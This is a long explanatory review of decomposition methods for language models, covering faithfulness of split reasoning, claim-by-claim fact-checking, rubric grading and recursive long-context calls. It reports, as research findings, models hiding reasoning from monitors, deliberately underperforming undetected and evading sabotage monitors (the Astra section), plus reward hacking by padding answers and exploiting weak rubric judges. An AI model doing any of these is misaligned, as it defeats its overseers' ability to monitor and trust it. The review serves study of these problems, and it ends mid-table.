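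More steps also mean more chances for error. *Resource-Friendly Dynamic Enhancement Chain for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) reports that, with a model of 8 billion parameters, planning all the steps at once produced chains 27 percent shorter on average than those from self-ask and another step-by-step method, and performed better overall. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), the model answers MuSiQue's subquestions in turn to build up answers to whole questions, but at evaluation it gets each question unsplit, much as in amplification followed by distillation.

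Most of these comparisons are between different ways of splitting, so they don't show whether a reasoning model gains anything from an explicit split. The closest evidence is still Liang and colleagues' experiment on competition mathematics, where, after longer training, the model that split problems kept only a small lead over the one that reasoned in the ordinary way.

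## Whether split-up reasoning is more faithful, from 2022

Explicitly splitting up a task may do little for a reasoning model's accuracy, but people may still want the split to see how the model reached its answer. Ought made this its main argument for decomposition in 2022. The argument holds only if the steps a model shows are the ones that determine its answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested whether this was true in 2023.

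### Supervising the process

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) contrasts *process-based* systems, in which people understand and supervise each step, with *outcome-based* systems, which learn end-to-end. Ought compared the process-based kind to the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though they had not watched similar telescopes succeed.

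Ought gave two reasons to prefer supervising the process. Some important tasks, such as forecasting what a policy will do over 30 years, produce results too late to learn from. And a system that learns to score well on results may do so in ways nobody wanted, such as tampering with the sensors that measure its success. If people approve steps because they make sense, there is no final score to cheat. But people can still approve a convincing step that is wrong, as Ought's judges often did in the film trials.

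Unlike the original hypothesis, this argument doesn't require a tree to match an unrestricted thinker, because a somewhat weaker system may be worth using if people can inspect it. The argument still depends on someone finding a workable way to split long tasks.

Ought conceded that competition would work against systems built from meaningful parts. End-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any single measure, and it had already replaced more structured methods in image recognition and language processing. If developers tune all the parts of a system to raise its final score, the parts drift from their original roles until nobody can interpret them separately.

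The term *process supervision* also came to cover work that does not split problems up. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a reward model trained on ratings of individual steps picked out correct maths solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers. The model that wrote the solutions saw the whole problem throughout. OpenAI did not know how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

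Ought applied its argument to Elicit, a research assistant that finds academic papers and answers questions about them. Someone who asks Elicit whether iron supplements would help them doesn't have a correct answer to compare the result with, but they can check whether each paper studied people like them and whether it reports a randomised trial.

### Finding the step that fails

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought improved these question-answering programs. A developer starts with a simple split and runs it on papers for which experts have written the correct answers. When an answer is wrong, the developer checks the inputs and outputs of every model call to find the step that failed. They then split that step further or repair it in another way, and rerun the program. Ought built a tool called ICE to display the calls, since one question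 could take hundreds.

The team started with Elicit's existing two-step program. A small model chose the most relevant paragraph of a paper, and a version of GPT-3 answered the question from it. The table gives accuracy on papers the team had set aside for testing.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a medical trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% |
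| List the experiments in a paper | 40% | 70% |
| List the groups of participants in each trial | 55% | 86% |
| Say how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

On the placebo task, the program had wrongly reported no placebo for 14 trials. In every case it had failed to choose the paragraph that most clearly said a placebo was used. Reppert and colleagues therefore had the model check each paragraph separately for whether the trial used a placebo, then combined the answers. They also added a branch that examined each group of participants. ICE showed that nearly all of the gain came from the paragraph-by-paragraph checks and almost none from this branch.

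The split program did much better than a rough end-to-end alternative, which put the paper into a single prompt and scored 69 percent on detecting placebos and 30 percent on describing them. But a short program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label", without a language model, scored 94 percent on detection and only 10 percent on descriptions. The description test had just 20 trials, so the improvement was from 5 correct answers to 13.

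For the last four tasks in the table, much of the improvement came from changes other than splitting up the task. Better selection of paragraphs raised the score on language-processing papers from 38 to 55 percent, and adding worked examples to the answering prompt raised it to 69. On the question of how well participants kept to their treatment, the same changes raised the score from 53 to 61 and then to 70 percent. For that question, the papers gave no information on 79 of the 135 groups, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 59 percent, more than the original program did.

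These results support the claim that visible steps help developers find faults, and give weaker support to the claim that further splitting is the best way to fix them. They don't show that a model's written reasoning explains its answer, a question Reppert and colleagues raised in an appendix. When a model reasons and answers in one text, nobody can be sure that it needed the reasoning. If one call writes the reasoning and another answers from that text alone, with nothing else that would let it solve the task, the reasoning must have contributed to the answer.

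### Three ways to reason about one question

A model's stated reasoning is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects what determined the answer. By 2023 researchers had found two common ways chain-of-thought reasoning can be unfaithful. A model may give the same answer regardless of what reasoning it writes. Or something in the prompt, such as the user's opinion, may influence both the reasoning and the answer without the model mentioning it.

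Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting a question reduces these problems. They used a model from Anthropic built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model answered in three ways:

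- With *chain of thought*, it reasons step by step in one text and then chooses an answer.
- With *chain-of-thought decomposition*, it also works in one text, but writes subquestions and answers them, such as when each band formed.
- With *factored decomposition*, it lists the subquestions, and a fresh call answers each one without seeing the original question. The model then fills these answers into any subquestions that depend on them and repeats the process. A final call sees the original question with all the subquestions and their answers.

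Each prompt contained the same 14 example questions with good demonstrations of the method. The researchers had adjusted the examples to correct faults they noticed, including subquestions that made no sense on their own.

To find out whether the model ignored its reasoning, the researchers cut the reasoning short after each step and asked for an answer each time. If the model already gives its final answer after one step of five, the other four probably made little difference. The researchers also had the model plant a mistake in one step, continue the reasoning from there, and answer again.

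To test for hidden influences, the researchers added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. In another test, they made "A" the correct answer to every example in the prompt and scored only questions with a different correct answer. The model never mentioned either influence in its stated reasoning, so a drop in accuracy meant that the reasoning had left something out.

| Measure | Direct answer, with examples | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
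|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |
| Points lost when every example answer is "A" | 7.1 | 1.2 | 2.8 | Gained 2.1 |

The sensitivity score is roughly the percentage of answers that differed from the final one, averaged over every point where the researchers cut the reasoning. They attributed the 2.1-point gain in the last row to noise, and that test showed no clear difference among the three methods.

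### What the fresh context adds

Chain-of-thought decomposition uses the same question-and-answer format as factored decomposition but without separate contexts, so it helps distinguish the effect of the format from that of separating contexts. The format accounts for most of the increase in the effect of planted mistakes, which rose from 9.6 to 28.7 percent without separate contexts. Subquestions often repeat an earlier answer word for word, so an error in that answer carries forward. Separate contexts account for nearly all of the increase in sensitivity to shortened reasoning.

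Fresh contexts also account for the resistance to a user's wrong suggestion. Splitting the question within a single context made the model more likely to follow the suggestion than ordinary reasoning did. In a fresh context, the call that answers "When was the band The Shins formed?" doesn't include the user's favoured answer, so the model can't adjust the date to support it. The same lack of context that helps here led to the wrong cell volume for the frog.

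Factored decomposition was 4.2 percentage points less accurate than chain of thought, and kept only about a third of chain of thought's improvement over direct answers. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it scored 85.7 percent, below the 88.0 percent for direct answers. Some subquestions still needed information that the fresh call answering them didn't have, and the model sometimes repeated them without fixing them.

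Factored decomposition was the least accurate of the three methods on neutral questions, but whether that is a reason to avoid it depends on how trustworthy the prompt is. When the user suggests a wrong answer, it becomes the most accurate. Subtracting the losses from the accuracies in the table leaves it at about 73 percent, compared with about 65 percent for chain of thought and 57 percent for chain-of-thought decomposition.

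The remaining loss of 9.2 points shows that the user's suggestion can still bias the answer, and it could do so in two obvious ways. First, the suggestion is in the prompt for writing the subquestions. If the user wrongly thinks Paramore came first, the model might ask when each band became famous instead of when it formed, and even correct subanswers could then mislead. Second, the suggestion is also in the prompt for the final answer, and the model may ignore subanswers that contradict it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately. An experimenter could do so by removing the suggestion from only one of the two prompts at a time.

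The final call didn't meet the condition in Ought's appendix either. It included the original question, and the model may well have known when both bands formed, so the model could answer without the reasoning. Over two-thirds of the planted mistakes should almost certainly have changed the answer, but only a third of the answers changed, even with factored decomposition.

Another test measured how often models disagreed with the user. Users introduced themselves as holding some view on philosophy, politics or language research, then asked a related question. A model that ignored the user's views would disagree half the time. Models disagreed 14.7 percent of the time with factored decomposition and 4.7 percent with chain of thought. But Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought this apparent improvement probably arose only because the subquestions left out who the user was. The chain-of-thought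 answers discussed the user's views openly, so they were biased but not unfaithful. If the user's background had been relevant, as a patient's age is to medical advice, leaving it out would have made the answers worse.

The experiment covered one model and four kinds of question, and nobody could check the measures against the model's true reasoning. Sensitivity to planted mistakes is an especially imperfect measure, because a model that notices and corrects an error looks less faithful than one that repeats it.

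### Reading the reasoning of newer models

Reasoning models write far longer chains of thought than the 2023 model, and developers now search them for signs of misbehaviour. *Monitorability*, which is distinct from faithfulness, is how well a person or program can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning the answer needed.

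*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that reasoning models are generally more faithful than other models, but that findings conflict because researchers measure faithfulness differently. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 found faithfulness rates as low as 25 percent for some kinds of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a comparison of 12 reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 89.9 percent and QwQ-32B 56.3 percent, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its score.

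Training may matter more than size in determining whether a model relies on its written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that one model needed its stated steps for 37 percent of answers, while another that uses as many parameters per word needed them for none. Reinforcement learning was the best predictor of this reliance in the paper's sample, though models from xAI and Google didn't fit the pattern. Users could also sway the models that relied on their reasoning more easily, so relying on written steps doesn't by itself protect against bias.

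In September 2026 OpenAI reported a decline in the monitorability of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the word "substantial" from the technical documentation's description of the decrease.

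These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide something. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions, and found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes some outside experts as more worried about the precedent. They fear that other companies will extend Astra's looped design, which runs data through the same layers repeatedly, until people can't read any of a model's reasoning.

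A decline of this kind strengthens the case for separate contexts in one respect, because they limit what a subanswer can take into account whether or not the model describes its reasoning honestly. But the reasoning within each call may still be hidden. If a subquestion takes an hour of unreadable thought, people learn only the question and the answer. Smaller subquestions leave less room for hidden reasoning but probably reduce accuracy further.

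Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2023 comparison on Astra or any other reasoning model. Researchers have adapted its planted-mistake test, but for reasoning in a single context. For example, *RFEval* (2026) inserts contrary reasoning and requires that it affect the output and that the model's reasoning and answer remain consistent. A model therefore can't pass by changing its answer without justification, which partly corrects the weakness of the older measure.

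The closest evidence on separate contexts concerns accuracy. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) found that an agent searching the web tends to justify its own earlier choices, and that a filter with a separate context was better at rejecting irrelevant pages. The comparison used 50 questions and GPT-4o, an older, non-reasoning model. In *The First Impression Problem* (2025), researchers deleted the question from a reasoning model's prompt after the model reached its first answer. The model then did less redundant reasoning and performed better on complex tasks, so a similar deletion might work for the final call in factored decomposition.

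The missing experiment could use existing software. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes coding assistants that hand tasks to subagents with separate contexts, mainly to keep the main context uncluttered. An experimenter could add a user's wrong suggestion to the main context and measure how often it changes the final answer, with and without subagents.

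## Checking long answers claim by claim, from 2023

Ought ended its trials of factored evaluation in 2019, but from 2023 researchers used the same idea to check the facts in language models' long answers. A program splits an answer into atomic claims, and a model checks each one against outside evidence. This identifies the wrong claims in a partly correct answer, which a single verdict on the whole answer can't do.

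### From a biography to a score

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was a physicist born in Warsaw in 1867. She won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics." A typical checking program then works as follows:

1. It splits the text into five claims: that Curie was a physicist, that she was born in Warsaw, that she was born in 1867, that she won two Nobel Prizes, and that both were in physics.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself. "She won two Nobel Prizes" becomes "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes".
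3. It searches Wikipedia or the web for passages about each claim.
4. It asks a model whether the passages support the claim. They support the first four but not the fifth, because Curie's second prize was in chemistry.
5. It divides the number of supported claims by the total, which gives 4/5, or 80 percent.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, wrote the last step as

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[a is supported by C],

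where *y* is the answer, *A* is its list of claims, *a* is one of those claims and *C* is the source of knowledge. The bracket counts as 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts it answers. If it scores 80 percent on Curie and 60 percent on someone else, and declines to write about a third person, its FActScore is 70 percent.

Min and colleagues asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into claims, one group of people corrected the split, and another checked the claims against Wikipedia. The average biography contained 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and cost $4 to check. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5 percent of the claims in a biography from InstructGPT, 58.3 percent from ChatGPT and 71.5 percent from Perplexity, which searches the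 web. When two people checked the same biographies, they agreed on 88 to 96 percent of the claims.

The researchers also automated the checking. For each system, the best automatic checker's score was within two percentage points of the human score. This overstates the checker's reliability, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out in an average. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a small Llama-based checker, but its overall scores were often less accurate because most of its mistakes were accepting false claims. The best checker also depended on which system wrote the biographies. One Llama-based version's score was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT's biographies and by 9.9 for Perplexity's.

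In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, which checks claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. A model splits the answer into claims, makes each one self-contained, drops the irrelevant ones, and searches several times before judging each of the rest. SAFE agreed with the human labels from *FActScore* on 72 percent of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. Some of the disagreements may come from different evidence, because the human checkers had used only Wikipedia. SAFE cost about 19 cents per answer, a twentieth of the price of human checking.

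Later work tried to extract better claims. Five of the 30 unsupported Perplexity claims that Min and colleagues examined were opinions, such as praise for an actor's "heroic" achievements. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) addressed this by extracting only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, which extracts a claim only when the model is confident that it has read the sentence correctly.

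Checking claims separately can take more than 100 seconds per answer. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues trained a small model to extract and check all the claims in one call. This is faster, but each claim is no longer checked in its own context.

By 2026, models rarely misstated a text when they split it into claims. In a hand check of 410 claims in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), one misstated the original answer and 13 made no sense out of context. In *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking veterinary answers, 11 of 120 passages were split badly, but correcting them hardly changed the scores. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports that models came closest to human-written claims when they made a sentence self-contained before splitting it.

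### How a flawed answer can score well

The same text can be split into claims in different ways, so scores can vary widely even when every claim accurately reflects the text. If the program treats each sentence about Curie as one claim, the score is 50 percent. If it uses the original five claims and adds two more, that she won at least one Nobel Prize and that at least one was in physics, the score is 6/7, or 86 percent. Comparisons between models are therefore fair only if the same program splits all the answers, and even then one model's style may lead to finer splitting.

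A model can also raise its score by padding its answer with obvious claims. If the biography adds that Curie was a person, was a woman, had a mother, had a father and lived in the nineteenth century, it scores 9/10, although it still gets the prizes wrong. Zhengping Jiang and colleagues showed in 2024 that obvious or repeated claims could inflate FActScore and similar measures. Their remedy, Core, keeps only informative claims that don't repeat one another.

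SAFE's own score could make padding more tempting. It combines precision with a form of recall, the number of supported claims divided by a target *K*, capped at 1. This stops a model from getting a top score with one safe sentence. But if *K* is 10, the five extra claims about Curie raise precision from 0.8 to 0.9 and recall from 0.4 to 0.9, so the combined score (F1) rises from 0.53 to 0.90.

Splitting can also remove context, as Ought's short quotes did. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) gives the example of an answer about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. The splitter from *FActScore* produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which names neither the aircraft nor what the factor affects. The splitter from *VeriScore* left out the sentence on what the aircraft's success depends on. When a model reviewed the splits for such faults and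 revised them, accuracy with the *FActScore* splitter rose from 57.9 to 67.0 percent on a set of ChatGPT answers.

True claims can also mislead when read together. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that says she was excluded from the line of succession but omits the most important step, how she returned to it and became queen. Every claim in the biography might be supported. They warn that the method may be unsuitable for text that deceives by implication.

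In another 2024 study, Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee found that models given documents about several people with the same name often merged them into one biography. Each claim was true of one of those people, so FActScore counted it as correct, even though the biography as a whole described nobody real. Their corrected measure first groups the claims by person, which a checker can't do if it is given only one claim at a time.

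### When splitting helps a checker

Hu and colleagues tested whether splitting a text improves the final verdict on it. They used short claims from Wikipedia and political fact-checks, and longer answers from ChatGPT and Bing Chat. They compared three splitters against no splitting, searched for evidence on each claim, and had three checking models of different strength score each claim from 0 to 1.

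They combined the scores with the harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 3/(1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1), or about 0.25. A text passes only if its harmonic mean is above 0.5, so the one doubtful claim makes this text fail. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing would score 50 percent.

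| Text and checker | No splitting | *VeriScore* splitter | WiCE splitter | *FActScore* splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On Wikipedia claims, two of the splitters improved AlignScore, the weak checker, but all three made MiniCheck worse. The *FActScore* splitter, which made the most claims, worsened the stronger checkers the most. On the ChatGPT answers, it produced 8.7 claims per text, compared with 5.1 from the *VeriScore* splitter.

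The researchers explained this as a trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) be the checker's accuracy on text of complexity *k*. Without splitting, accuracy is roughly *A*(*k*₀)(1 − *e*), where *k*₀ is the complexity of the whole text and *e* is the chance that a search misleads the checker. With splitting, it is roughly *A*(*k*₁)(1 − *E*), where *k*₁ is the lower complexity of the parts and *E* combines the errors from bad splits and from many more searches.

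Suppose, with invented numbers, that *e* is 0.05 and *E* is 0.20. If a weak checker is right 60 percent of the time on whole texts and 80 percent on parts, splitting the text raises its overall accuracy from 57 to 64 percent. If a strong checker is right 85 percent of the time on whole texts and 92 percent on parts, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from about 81 to 74 percent, because simpler claims help it less and the added noise is the same.

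The formula also predicts that splitting helps more with longer texts. Hu and colleagues tested this by joining between one and nine sentences from Bing Chat answers and telling GPT-4o how many claims to split each text into. For single sentences, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of claims never exceeded the number of sentences, which suggests that splitting a text into its smallest facts usually produces too many claims.

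Another test of length was less convincing. The researchers added the preceding sentences to each Wikipedia claim but kept the original labels, even though the added sentences could contain errors. MiniCheck's accuracy without splitting fell from 80.0 to 55.5 percent, and with splitting it was at most 56.5 percent. The researchers also did not measure *e* and *E* separately, so the formula explains the pattern but can't yet predict whether splitting will help a particular system.

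Other studies support the idea that strong checkers gain little from splitting. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and cost two to four times as much. In *QuanTemp* (2024), splitting raised the F1 score on claims about numbers by 31.6 percent. But *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting reduced performance when a model made several attempts at each numerical claim. The repeated attempts already covered different aspects of the claim, and some subquestions led the model to side issues.

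Splitting a claim into subclaims also needs evidence that fits each subclaim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised F1 by about 6 points when each subclaim came with its own evidence. When every subclaim came with the same evidence for the whole claim, the gain disappeared, and on another dataset the score fell by nearly 7 points. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) has a program learn how finely to split claims instead of fixing this in advance.

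### Grading research with a tree

Research code is harder to grade than a biography because there is no encyclopedia to check it against. Graders can instead use a *rubric*, a list of criteria written beforehand. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to test whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch and running the experiments. The agents did not see the rubrics.

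Each rubric is a decomposition tree. Its root is the requirement that the submission has reproduced the paper's main contributions. The researchers divided this into narrower requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each *leaf*, a requirement with nothing below it, in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total. An author of each paper helped write its rubric, which took several weeks.

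Each leaf tests whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. A leaf scores 1 or 0, and every requirement above it gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose a root has three branches, with weight 1 for data preparation, 3 for the method and 2 for the results. If a submission scores 1 on data preparation, 0.5 on the method and 0 on the results, its overall score is (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0)/6, or about 42 percent.

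Ought's weakest-link rule would have given this submission no credit. Averaging rewards partial progress, which is useful for comparing agents that rarely finish, but an average score doesn't show whether anything works. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4 percent when the researchers graded only its code and 24.4 percent when they also graded the runs and results. The two kinds of score had a correlation of only 0.48 across o1's attempts.

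Grading one submission by hand took experts tens of hours, so the researchers built a model judge that grades one leaf at a time. The judge is also given the paper, related requirements and the most relevant files, so it has more context than a participant in factored evaluation. They tested it on five partial replications that people had graded. With o3-mini, the judge reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking. It cost $66 per submission, against an estimated $1,200 for an expert. A judge built on o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830.

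Starace and colleagues noted that a more reliable judge needs a less detailed rubric, which agrees with the finding that strong fact-checkers gain less from splitting. They acknowledged that their rubric trees don't specify exactly which requirements depend on which others, so an agent may get credit for a step that depends on a faulty one. They also could not rule out loopholes in trees with thousands of leaves. A submission loses marks only for mistakes that the rubric's writers anticipated.

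### Rubrics as training rewards

These gaps matter more when developers train a model on its rubric scores, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. In this kind of reinforcement learning, each question has its own criteria, and the reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight. The formula is the same as FActScore's, except that the criteria have unequal weights and are fixed in advance.

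In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, awarded the marks in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in others. A panel of three frontier models checked the marks but had no part in training. The researchers counted how many of the criteria the model had newly learned to satisfy were rejected by the whole panel.

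With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited a point that the answer only implied, or accepted a statement that was on the right topic but was not the required one. The first kind made up 36 percent of the cases, and splitting compound criteria further might help with it.

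Using the strong judge did not solve the other problem. The panel preferred the model's answers after medical training with that judge on 85.8 percent of questions when it graded with the rubric, but it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when it compared whole answers without the rubric. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

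The likely cause is that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 8.6 percent depended on correctness or on leaving something out. People can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it might go wrong. The trained model therefore wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones, much as padding raises a FActScore. Mahmoud and colleagues had only correlational evidence for this explanation and ran each training setup once. The panel was also made up of models, which may share the judges' faults.

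Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to see when a model begins to exploit them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random part of the rubric at each training step to make it harder to exploit, and find that removing 30 to 50 percent works best. The method can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the rubric before training starts.

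## Recursive calls over inputs too long for one model, 2023–2026

Besides splitting up the judging of a text, as claim checkers and rubrics do, systems can split up the reading. They do this because the input doesn't fit into one model's context or because the model does worse as the input gets longer. The usual method is *map-reduce*, which CrowdForge borrowed for its encyclopedia articles. Worker models each process one chunk of the text, and a manager model merges the results. The tree of book summaries used this method over several levels.

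### Links between chunks

Map-reduce fails when the meaning of one chunk depends on another. Suppose someone asks how much notice a tenant has to give under a 300-page lease. Clause 14 on page 20 requires three months. An amendment on page 280 replaces "three" with "six" in clause 14, without mentioning notice. The worker given page 280 has no evidence that the amendment is relevant, so the manager receives only the three-month figure.

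Sometimes a better instruction solves the problem. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which the system has to find the second smallest number in a long list. Suppose one chunk contains 3, 5 and 14 and another contains 6, 9 and 20. If each worker returns the second smallest number in its chunk, the manager gets 5 and 9 and can't determine whether 5 is the smallest or second smallest number in the list. If each worker instead returns its two smallest numbers, the manager gets 3, 5, 6 and 9 and can find the answer. Xu and colleagues had a planner model write such instructions.

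They traced the errors of these systems to three sources:

- *Task noise* is what the split itself loses, even if every worker and the manager do as well as possible.
- *Aggregator noise* comes from a manager that combines correct results badly.
- *Model noise* comes from workers that make mistakes on their own chunks, and it grows with the length of text that a model has to read.

For each source, they defined a fidelity ρ, the share of the score that survives that stage. The three multiply:

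ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(aggregator) × ρ(model)

With invented values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, the system keeps about 77 percent of the ideal score. A stronger model that reads everything at once loses nothing to splitting or merging, but the divided system does better if the length of the text reduces the stronger model's fidelity to 0.60.

Xu and colleagues measured loss as −log ρ, so that the losses from the three sources add up. They proved that, beyond some input length, weaker models working on chunks beat a stronger model working on the whole input if two conditions hold. The strong model's loss must grow faster than linearly with input length, and each chunk must add at most a fixed amount of loss to the divided system.

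This is only a relative guarantee. If each chunk multiplies the divided system's score by 0.99, the score falls to 37 percent of the ideal after 100 chunks and 2 percent after 400. The first condition also eventually fails on a multiple-choice test, because a model that has lost track of the text still gets some answers right by guessing.

In experiments with inputs of 128,000 tokens, splitting helped with finding numbers, answering questions and summarising. It made little difference to looking up a value in a list, and it hurt performance at identifying a character from a long dialogue, where the clues were spread across chunks. Overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens helped little. The best chunk size varied. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 16,000 tokens on one set of questions and 8,000 on summaries. Xu and colleagues could not observe the three kinds of noise separately and inferred them from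 how scores changed with chunk size, so their account explains results better than it predicts a new system's score.

### The prompt as a variable

Map-reduce reads every chunk once, whatever the question. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model decide how to go through the text. It works like this:

1. The software stores the whole prompt as a variable in a Python session. The prompt can be far longer than the model's context.
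2. The main model, called the *root*, receives only a description of the variable, including its length and how to read parts of it.
3. The root writes code, for example to print the opening lines or search for a name.
4. The session runs the code and shows the root a shortened version of anything it prints. Full results stay in variables.
5. The code can also make *sub-calls*, which send part of the text to a language model and store its answer.
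6. These steps repeat until the root gives an answer or names a variable that contains it.

Suppose the prompt contains thousands of short questions, and the task is to count the ones about places. A keyword search would miss many of them, so the root might write:

```
labels = []
for question in questions:
    labels.append(model("Is this about a person, a place or a number? " + question))
print(labels.count("place"))
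```

These four lines can make thousands of sub-calls, and ordinary code does the counting. Many earlier agents could delegate work to other model calls, but they had to write out each request, which limited them to a few calls. The final variable can also be longer than any text the root could write in a single response.

Much like a participant in factored cognition, a sub-call sees only the text that the code sends it. The root also has a context limit. In Ought's recipes, a programmer wrote the splitting procedure in advance, but here the model writes it after looking at the input and can change it when the results look wrong.

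The *recursion depth* limits how far delegation can go. At depth 0, the root has the Python session but can't make sub-calls. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary language model. At depth 2 or more, the models it calls have their own Python sessions and can delegate further.

### How the work grows with the input

Zhang and colleagues argued that a model's usable context depends on the task as well as the number of tokens. They grouped tasks by how much of the text matters as the input gets longer.

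In a *constant* task, the amount of relevant text stays the same as the input grows. One example is finding a single phrase in unrelated text, which good models can now do with a million tokens. BrowseComp-Plus is harder because each question needs facts from several of 1,000 documents, but the number of relevant documents doesn't grow with the collection. CodeQA's questions are about a fixed number of files in a codebase.

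In a *linear* task, nearly every line matters, so doubling the text doubles the work. OOLONG is linear because its entries are unlabeled questions, and the model has to work out the type of each one before it can count or compare the types.

In a *quadratic* task, the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries, so doubling the number of entries roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Zhang and colleagues made OOLONG-Pairs to test performance on such tasks. These tasks don't always require a model call for every pair. If the task is to list all pairs of entries that both concern places, a model can label each entry once and a program can form the pairs.

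### Results with GPT-5

The table shows scores out of 100, with the average cost per task in brackets where the paper gives one. GPT-5 was the root model, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls. The *compaction agent* summarises what it has read whenever its context fills up. OpenCode, a coding agent that can search files, received the text as a file.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
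|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction agent | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
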